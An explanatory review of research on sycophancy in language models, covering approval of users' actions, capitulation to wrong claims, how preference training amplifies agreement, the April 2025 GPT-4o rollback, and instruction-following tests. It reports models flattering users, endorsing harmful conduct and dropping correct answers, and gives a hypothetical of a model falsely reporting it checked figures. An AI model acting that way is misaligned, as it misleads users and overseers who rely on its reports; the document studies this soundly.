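Most personal advice can't be checked against a correct answer the way climate facts can, so researchers who study excessive approval usually compare models with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", even when the user described deception, illegal acts or other harms.

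The 49% could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If people endorse a user's action 39% of the time, a relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58% (0.39 × 1.49), while a difference of 49 points would put them at 88%.

The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title suggests that the figure is in points. It used three collections of material:

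| Material | Human rate | Reported difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,027 requests for general advice | 39% | 47% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful actions | not given | 47% (the models' own rate) |

The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and no relative increase on zero can produce 51%, so that figure must be in percentage points. The chart for the advice requests also labels each model with its difference from the 39% human rate. If the figure for the advice requests is in percentage points too, the models endorsed the user's action in about 86% of them. But some doubt remains, because the abstract in *Science* uses the ordinary wording for a relative increase and its figures differ slightly from the preprint's.

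The 86% rate covers only replies that explicitly took a position on what the user had done. For the advice requests, the typical model did this in 885 of 3,027 replies. Models were very likely to approve when they took a position, but most of the time they didn't clearly take one.

Many of the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and from advice columnists. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these answers probably reflect American norms, and people who comment on strangers' quarrels may also be blunter than a friend. A gap between models and this group therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models approve too much.

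Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, look at what else such replies contain. They build on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people try to maintain in company. A reply can protect the user's face by praising them or by avoiding anything that challenges them. On the advice requests, models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Models also avoided direct guidance more often (84% compared with 21%) and more often accepted the user's framing of the problem (88% compared with 60%).

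Some of this is harmless or even kind. When one user, a new mother, wanted more confidence in making friends, DeepSeek told her that her feelings were "completely normal", while the human reply told her to join a group for mothers and babies. DeepSeek's reply is warmer but less practical, and neither reply misleads her. Accepting the user's framing can do more harm. When someone writes that constant self-improvement is why they have never had a relationship, a reply that calls this a fascinating observation leaves a doubtful theory unchallenged.

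The most convincing part of *ELEPHANT* compares a model's answers to both sides of the same conflict, instead of comparing its answers with Reddit's verdicts. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. In one, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother says "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini sided with the daughter both times, while GPT-4o told each of them that she was not in the wrong. On average, the 11 models sided with both people in 48% of conflicts.

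Neither a strict nor a lenient moral outlook easily explains this result, because a model with a consistent view should usually blame the same person in both versions. But the test may overstate the problem a little. The model had to choose between two verdicts, so it could not answer that both people had a point. GPT-4o may also have made the second story more sympathetic than the real person's conduct deserved.

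### What approval does to the people who receive it

The *Science* paper also includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. The preprint describes two of them in detail, with 1,604 participants between them.

In one study, 804 people each read about a dispute in which the Reddit community had blamed the user but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the user's behavior, and answered questions as if they were that user. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the endorsement rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than those who read the criticism. They were also 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing, taking action to put things right or changing their own behavior.

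In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model to be either sycophantic or not. The effects went in the same direction but were smaller, at 1.04 points for being in the right and 0.49 for repair. One might expect this, since people already have their own knowledge and feelings about a quarrel before they spend a few minutes chatting about it. The smaller figures are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

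In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Accounting for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits hardly changed the results, so the effect wasn't limited to unusually gullible people. One possible reason for the effect is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

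These experiments compare an approving model with a critical one, without a control group that received no advice. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than approval making them less willing. The experiments also measured what people said they would do and didn't check whether they apologized. The findings about trust are harder to dismiss, and they matter to companies as well as users. Fortune (2026) quotes the study's warning that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". That engagement gives developers a reason to train models to be approving.

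### The same situation with different social cues

A model's approval also depends on how the user tells the story. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models material from *ELEPHANT* in eight versions with the same facts. One version was neutral. Five others each added a line conveying confidence, doubt, distress, a wish for reassurance or other people's agreement with the user. Another suggested an opposing view, and the last told the model to judge independently.

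They gave each reply a score of 1 if it was sycophantic and 0 if it was not, and then compared every pair of versions:

sensitivity = number of pairs with different scores ÷ number of pairs

Eight versions make 28 pairs. If a model approves in seven versions and disapproves in one, seven pairs differ, and the sensitivity is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25. If it approves in only four, 16 pairs differ and the sensitivity is 0.57, the highest possible. A model that always approves scores zero, as does one that never approves. Sensitivity therefore measures how easily the user's presentation changes a model's verdict, not how sycophantic the model is.

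Sycophancy and sensitivity to the cues did not always rise together. On the advice requests, the models approved so often in every version that the cues could make little difference. When the models had to agree or disagree with statements that contained an unsupported assumption, they were generally less sycophantic but often more sensitive to the cues.

Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often made models more approving, while an opposing view or an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. Someone who is upset may well need a gentler reply, but being upset doesn't change who was at fault in an argument, so a good response would change its tone without changing its verdict. Asking for reassurance is a borderline case because it comes close to asking for agreement.

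Some of the measured sensitivity is probably noise. A GPT-4-based judge scored the open-ended advice, and in a sample of 500 replies its scores matched those of human annotators 86.4% of the time. Its mistakes could make two versions look different when the model's position was the same. The models tested were small or fairly old, with none newer than Qwen3, so the size of the effect may be different in leading systems.

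### Where recent models stand

Sycophancy still occurs in commercial systems. In its 2026 figures for real conversations, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Both areas have few facts to check, and in a dispute between two people the model usually gets only one person's account.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave difficult factual multiple-choice questions to two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and to two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. When a user suggested an answer that differed from the model's own, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Even models from the same company and generation can therefore differ greatly in how often they adopt a user's answer.

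These numbers include cases where the model was right to adopt the user's suggestion, so they are not rates of sycophancy. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user's suggestion was right. A model that adopted all of those suggestions and no others would score 50%, and it would be a better assistant than either Claude model.

### When a model should change its mind

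The main objection to many sycophancy tests is that people often know things a model doesn't. A user may have the medicine packet in front of them, speak the language in question or remember what their contract says. A model that never gave way to a user would pass a test of capitulation, but it would be frustrating to work with because it would reject correct information too.

How far an objection should move a model depends on how sure the model was and how much the objection reveals. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

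new odds = old odds × P(objection if the answer is right) ÷ P(objection if the answer is wrong)

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1, that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The user says no, and users are right about such questions 70% of the time. The new odds are 9 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of 79%. The model should keep its answer but express less confidence. If it had started at 60%, the same objection would lower the probability to 39%, and the model should switch to no.

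If the user then repeats the objection word for word, nothing should change, because the model already knows what the user thinks. That makes capitulation to a third or fourth repetition much harder to defend than a change after the first. (Insistence may reveal a little about how confident someone is, but people can be very confident about false things.)

Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a flawed version of this useful process. They say models revise their answers in response to almost any claim in the conversation and give a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. The usual explanation is that the model is trying to please the user. To compare the two explanations, the researchers kept a false claim the same and changed who made it.

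The models followed the false claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source, which is the opposite of what an overwhelming tendency to please the user would produce.

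But an unsupported claim changed the models' answers more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This could reflect some remaining sycophancy, or a reasonable assumption that someone who asks a question knows more about it than an unnamed third party does.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models whether the answer would go to the user, who might respond, or only to an independent grader. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, so the models don't seem to adjust their answers according to whether the user will see them. This is limited evidence against the usual explanation, because training that rewards agreement could produce a general habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only accuracy counted, which may have reduced any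 attempt to please the user.

A model that rarely gives way does not necessarily have good judgment. In their tests, Sonnet 5 adopted the alternative answer 98% of the time when a credible source suggested it and 78% of the time when the user did. For Opus 5, the rates were 27% and 21%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it made little distinction between a credible source and a user's hunch, and it resisted suggestions that would have corrected its mistakes. Sonnet 5 distinguished between the two sources more clearly but accepted suggestions from both far too easily.

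### Telling updating from yielding

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for calling a change in a model's response sycophantic. The user must express a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the response must move toward it, and the move must make the response a worse guide to the truth. For instance, the response might leave a false premise unexamined, sound more certain than the evidence allows or omit an important alternative.

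All three conditions are necessary. A reply that acknowledges a grieving user's feelings meets the first and perhaps the second, but it does not distort the truth, so it is ordinary empathy. A model that corrects a date after the user quotes the relevant document also moves toward the user's position, but for a good reason. A reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, as when a model praises the strengths of a business plan but does not mention its fatal flaw.

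The third condition matters most, and it requires judgment. Li, Barry and colleagues have tried their rule on only 48 examples so far. The second condition is also difficult to apply to a single conversation, because "moving toward" the user means comparing the answer with what the model would otherwise have said. Someone who reads only the final exchange cannot tell whether the model would have praised the same business plan if a rival had written it.

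An experiment can supply that comparison by changing one thing at a time. Updating and yielding lead to different predictions:

| Change to the conversation | A model that updates | A model that yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user adds good evidence | Changes its answer much more often | Changes it about as often as before |
| The user repeats the claim or sounds upset | Changes it no more often | Changes it more often |
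| A third party with the same knowledge makes the claim | Changes it about as often | Changes it less often |
| The user's suggestion is right instead of wrong | Follows it more often | Follows it about as often |

The test would also need a neutral follow-up, such as "Please check your answer", to measure how often the model changes its answer without pressure. And it should include questions that the model first got wrong. If every first answer is correct, as in the UNESCO test, any change is a mistake, and a model that never changes its answer gets the best score.

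The finding that models are sensitive to a source's record fits the first row of this table and suggests updating. The effect of distress in *SyPS* fits the second row and suggests yielding, although it concerns judgments about conduct rather than facts. The same model may well do both, depending on the question.

A fair score would then report both how often a model drops a correct answer when the user merely disagrees and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user gives a good reason. Both rates would be 0% for a model that never changes its answer and 100% for one that always agrees with the user. To keep the first rate low and the second high, a model must distinguish a good reason from mere disagreement.

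The second rate is hard to define for personal advice, which rarely has a correct answer to restore. A version of the two-sided test from *ELEPHANT* could replace it. The researcher would give the model both people's accounts together and change only which person is the user. The facts would stay the same, so they could not explain a change in the verdict.

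## How training produces agreement with the user

A developer can make a model overly agreeable without intending to reward flattery. If raters even slightly prefer agreeable answers, preference training can turn that preference into a large change in the model's behavior. Some sycophancy also arises before preference training, either before the model has had any training as an assistant or when it first learns from examples of good replies.

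### How a small preference becomes a large one

In the classic form of preference training, a rater compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score, or reward. The Bradley–Terry rule connects the scores to the choices:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of replies a and b, and the sigmoid function turns the difference between them into a probability. Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time.

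Suppose a user says that Mars has three moons. One reply agrees, and the other says that it has two. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, its score must be higher by

ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Developers then train the language model to write replies that score well. With nothing to restrain it, the model could drift into odd text that happens to get high scores, so the training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is to maximize

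average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

where both averages are over the new model's replies and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. This requires r − β × ln(new ÷ old) to be the same for every reply, which means that

new probability = old probability × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

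Because the formula divides the reward by β, a small β magnifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. The table shows the result if the model chooses only between these two replies.

| Agreeing reply before training | After training |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 88% |

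With β = 1, a model that started at 50% would end at 55%, the same as the raters. With β = 0.1, it would end at 88%, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed. A model that was already sure of the right answer would change much less. Real training only approximates this formula, because reward models make errors and developers stop training before it reaches the optimum.

### When agreement earns a higher reward

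In practice there are many ways to agree with a user and many ways to correct one, and their scores vary. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that ideal training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r ÷ β) is higher for the starting model's agreeing replies than for its correcting ones. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known kind of preference training.)

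This amounts to comparing average scores when the penalty is strong, but the highest-scoring replies matter most when it is weak. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies score one point below a typical correction, while the tenth is unusually warm and well written and scores one point above it. Training makes agreement rarer with a penalty strength of β = 1 but more common with β = 0.1, because at the lower value the one excellent reply outweighs the other nine.

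Raters can also favor agreement in most comparisons without giving it a higher average score. If they prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons but reject it 95% of the time in the tenth, the reply that corrects the user has the higher average score.

Shapira and his co-authors tested whether publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies to pick from. On the other questions, it made agreement less common.

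The 55% in the Mars example is a realistic figure for the raters' bias. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of replies for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. All else equal, no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a reply by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' choices, but raters also favored truthful replies.

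Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. Hiring more raters won't necessarily reduce this bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree with one another would not detect it.

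### Whether raters really prefer agreement

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it is not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. To account for this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a model judge to label whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed with the claim more than the other reply did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

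| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters had a modest overall preference for agreement, and some of it was justified because they liked agreement with true statements. But a model could still learn from those examples that agreeing is rewarded, and then also agree when the user is wrong.

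The largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions. That fits the conjecture about such raters. But the datasets also differ in topics, the models that wrote the replies and the instructions to raters, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train models on the three datasets to see how much sycophancy each would produce.

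Many developers now use a model instead of a person to judge replies, and the judge's written instructions can introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with each set of instructions, and separately with instructions that favored the opposite value.

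After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies when the judge favored the value, 37.9% when it was neutral, and 36.9% when it favored the opposite. The gap between the highest and lowest figures grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers had selected values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects.

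### Agreement without examples of agreement

A model can also become more sycophantic from training data that does not appear to reward agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data. They challenged its correct answers to 1,000 exam questions with 11 objections. The model gave up its answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterward.

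Blank and colleagues found no obvious cause in the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples. None of those 11 showed a model wrongly giving in. The preferred replies agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%).

The difference came from which models had written the replies. In about half of the examples, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model wrote better replies, but it also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, OLMo gave up 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, it gave up 0.6%.

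The mathematics offers an explanation. OLMo's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. It rearranges the earlier formula, so that the reward for a reply is β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability), up to a constant. If one model writes all the preferred replies and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is

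ln(probability under the preferred model ÷ probability under the rejected model)

Training therefore makes OLMo more like the large Qwen model and less like the small one, even in ways that no single example shows. Across 15 OLMo models trained on replies from different pairs of models, the ratio of the pair's capitulation rates explained about three quarters of the variation in OLMo's own rate. Ordinary supervised training on the preferred replies alone had less than half the effect of DPO.

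Blank and colleagues discarded up to 60,000 of the training pairs that most resembled the change in OLMo's internal activations, but the model remained as sycophantic as before. Training on as few as 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to make it just as sycophantic.

The 0.6% rate is not necessarily an improvement, because this test, like UNESCO's, gives the best score to a model that ignores every correction.

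### Measuring how far a claim moves a model

Preference training cannot explain all sycophancy, because some studies have found it in base models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) to find where sycophancy begins. The checkpoints came from five model lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) and had seven or eight billion parameters. Each answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

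Yao and colleagues gave the model each question twice, once alone and once with a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in front of it. They read off the probability of each option and calculated three things:

- The gap is how far the model's original answer leads the suggested one, measured as ln(probability of original answer ÷ probability of suggested answer).
- The push is the gap without the claim minus the gap with it.
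- A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.10. After the user suggests the wrong option, the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.55. The log-probability gap between the correct and wrong options falls from ln(0.80 ÷ 0.10) = 2.08 to ln(0.35 ÷ 0.55) = −0.45. The suggestion therefore reduces the gap by 2.53 and makes the wrong option more likely than the correct one.

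Suppose another model starts with probabilities of 0.98 for the correct option and 0.01 for the wrong one, a gap of 4.58. If the claim reduces this gap by the same amount, to 2.05, the model keeps its answer, and the correct option is still almost eight times as likely as the wrong one. If we counted only flips, the second model would seem more resistant, even though the claim influenced both models equally.

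This distinction matters because post-training (all training after the base model) made the models much firmer. It multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over its closest rival by between two and 20, while accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few points. A firmer model is more likely to keep its answer when a user disagrees, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Which stage produces which behavior

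Deference was already present in the base models. A claim in the prompt always moved them toward the option it named, and a professor's claim usually moved them more than one from a stranger who was "wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model lineage on each dataset. In 196 of 200 cases, the claim that moved the base model more also moved the finished model trained from it more.

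Much of this early deference was crude, though. Writing "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. In base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as this bare mention, and the user's opinion added only about one unit. Post-training raised the effect of a user's or professor's claim to between two and four units above a bare mention in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama models. So deference starts in the base model, and some kinds of post-training strengthen it considerably.

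Capitulation followed a different pattern. The researchers replied to each answer with, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral mostly kept their correct answers, especially firm ones. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter, so the researchers could not score it. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model at the same level of firmness. Even on the fifth of questions where they were firmest, the finished models dropped 6% to 52% of their correct answers.

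Replying "I think the answer is B" changed the models' answers even more often. The post-trained models switched to the wrong option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers, but Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of its firmest, so post-training does not inevitably make models switch this often. Even the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time in response to this stronger challenge.

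Models already capitulated to users after supervised training, before any preference training. In Tülu 3, capitulation peaked at that point and fell with preference training, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Blank and colleagues also found that preference training slightly reduced capitulation in the official Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 3. When they trained Tülu 3 on replies from the large and small Qwen models instead, its capitulation rate more than doubled. The effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on the data.

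### Why earlier studies disagreed

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier researchers reached different conclusions partly because they measured different behaviors. Perez and colleagues (2022) tested deference by putting the user's opinions in the prompt, and reported strong agreement even in large models with no preference training. Other researchers measured capitulation by challenging finished assistants in conversation, and traced it to later training.

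In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' single-message tests on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree. An OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, however, were clearly sycophantic.

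In the discussion that followed, Perez suggested that the two analyses had counted agreement differently, and another reader noticed that the prompts ended differently. Nostalgebraist tested both changes, and neither affected the results much. The results may differ because the companies trained their base models on different text. The test's wording may also help explain why OpenAI's base models seemed to agree with the user less than those in Yao and colleagues' study. Much of the effect in that study came from merely mentioning an option such as "B", which the user's biography in Perez and colleagues' test never does.

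Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that are harder to reconcile with those of Yao and colleagues. They tested five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument and a fake earlier answer from the model. Four of the five base models switched to the wrong option on at most 4% as many questions as their instruction-tuned versions did, but Qwen2.5's base model switched more often than its instruction-tuned version. In OLMo 2, the switching rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised training.

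Yao and colleagues say this fits their account, because counting flips can miss a claim's influence on a base model. But they also found that when the claim came before the question, post-trained models were firmer and flipped less than their base models, the opposite of Gupta and colleagues' result. The two studies used different cues and prompt formats, and some of the cues, such as the fake earlier answer, resemble a conversation more than a claim in a prompt. Neither team tested whether these differences explain the conflicting results.

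The evidence about capitulation also conflicts. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with three to four billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a simple challenge.

Larger models may behave differently too. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Claims moved these models about as far as the smaller ones, and post-training again made them firmer, but they gave a professor's claims more weight relative to the user's. These checks measured firmness and push, but not capitulation. Every measurement in the study also comes from the first letter of an answer to a multiple-choice question. Reasoning before replying might lead a model to resist a bad suggestion or to accept it, and excessive approval in personal advice could have a different cause.

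### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training that made a model more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

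The first of OpenAI's two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It described the resulting replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

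Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it remains unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were likely to favor the same agreeable replies that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called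 this "the wrong call", added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when test results were good.

OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested whether information about the user increases sycophancy in 14 models. They created messages from fictional users, designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and sometimes put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

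A profile of someone else had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Putting a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the message reduced the increase to 2.4 points. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use because the messages were written for those profiles. Still, the results show that a tendency from training can become stronger when a product gives the model a description of the user.

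### Replies that only look compliant

Preference training rewards replies based on what the rater can see. Suppose a user asks for every figure in a report to be checked and the report then summarized. One model checks the figures and says in its reply that it could not confirm two of them. Another checks none but writes, "I have checked all the figures", and its reply reads more smoothly. A rater who sees only the text may well prefer the second reply.

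The earlier formula shows how much this could matter. If raters discover the false statement one time in ten and then always reject the reply, but otherwise prefer it 60% of the time, the reply wins 54% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.6). This gives it a reward advantage of 0.16. With β = 0.1, training makes its odds about five times as high, even though most raters in this example want the model to follow the instruction.

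The same could happen with a summary that is slightly over its word limit or a contract clause that is softer than the user asked for. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models usually preferred truthful replies but sometimes chose convincingly written wrong ones. Their evidence is about factual accuracy rather than following instructions, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

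Automatic checks avoid this problem for instructions that a program can verify, but they can still reward empty replies such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

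## Whether models represent what a request means

Training explains why models tend to agree with users or pass over an instruction, but not how a model processes a particular request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report without the price, and the summary gives the price. The instruction may be missing from the model's activations, the numbers it computes from the text. It may be present but influence the next word less than the report's mentions of the price do. Or the model may have represented a different instruction and followed that one.

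| Explanation | What happened to "don't mention the price" | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The activations are much the same with or without it | No probe can detect the instruction |
| Outweighed | The activations carry it, but the report's talk of the price has more effect | A probe detects it, and strengthening its signal makes the model comply |
| Misread | The activations carry something else, such as "don't criticize the price" | The model consistently does what the other instruction would require |

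A model can also fail because a task is too hard for it, so researchers need to rule that out first. Even then, they can't tell from a single bad summary whether the model failed to represent the instruction or represented it but other influences outweighed it, because both failures produce the same text.

### Instructions for the wrong task

An early test of whether models use the meaning of an instruction was to give them the wrong one. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates to put around the sentences. Some included the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?" Misleading templates included a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports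 news, and irrelevant ones included a remark about boiling bonito flakes.

Models, even GPT-3, learned the task from a few labeled examples just as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones, and often as fast with misleading ones. T0++, an early instruction-tuned model, received no examples and scored 78% both with a proper question and with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged their grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

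Webson and Pavlick found that models did far worse when no words joined the two sentences, so ignoring the templates can't fully explain the results. The meaning of the answer words also mattered. After 32 examples, one model scored about 22 points lower when it had to say "no" for yes and "yes" for no. The result for T0++ is more informative than the results on learning speed, because labeled examples show what the task is and so make an instruction less necessary.

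The experiment also relied on the assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found it was wrong. With an irrelevant remark about Middle English between the sentences, people gave the expected answer 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for T0++. People apparently guess the task when they see two sentences and a choice of yes or no, so when a model does the same, that is not evidence that it lacks understanding.

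Misleading instructions gave a different result. The researchers chose sentences for which the misleading question and the usual task had opposite answers. People generally answered the question they were asked, while T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do the usual task. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but not always. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered that question, while GPT-4 always did the usual task.

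In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (July 2026), Farajidizaji and Raina tested how newer models handle such conflicts. They asked five Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment or double the answer to a sum. They counted failures only on items that the model got right under an ordinary instruction, which largely rules out a lack of ability as the cause. The table gives the results for questions about short reading passages.

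| Parameters | Correct when asked for the right option | Of those, still correct when asked for a wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% |

Picking one of the four options at random would also give the right answer 25% of the time, so only the largest model clearly avoided it. Still, this is the reverse of what Jang and colleagues found with GPT-3 in 2022, when larger models were worse at giving incorrect answers on request. Size does not remove the problem completely. On one set of sums, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

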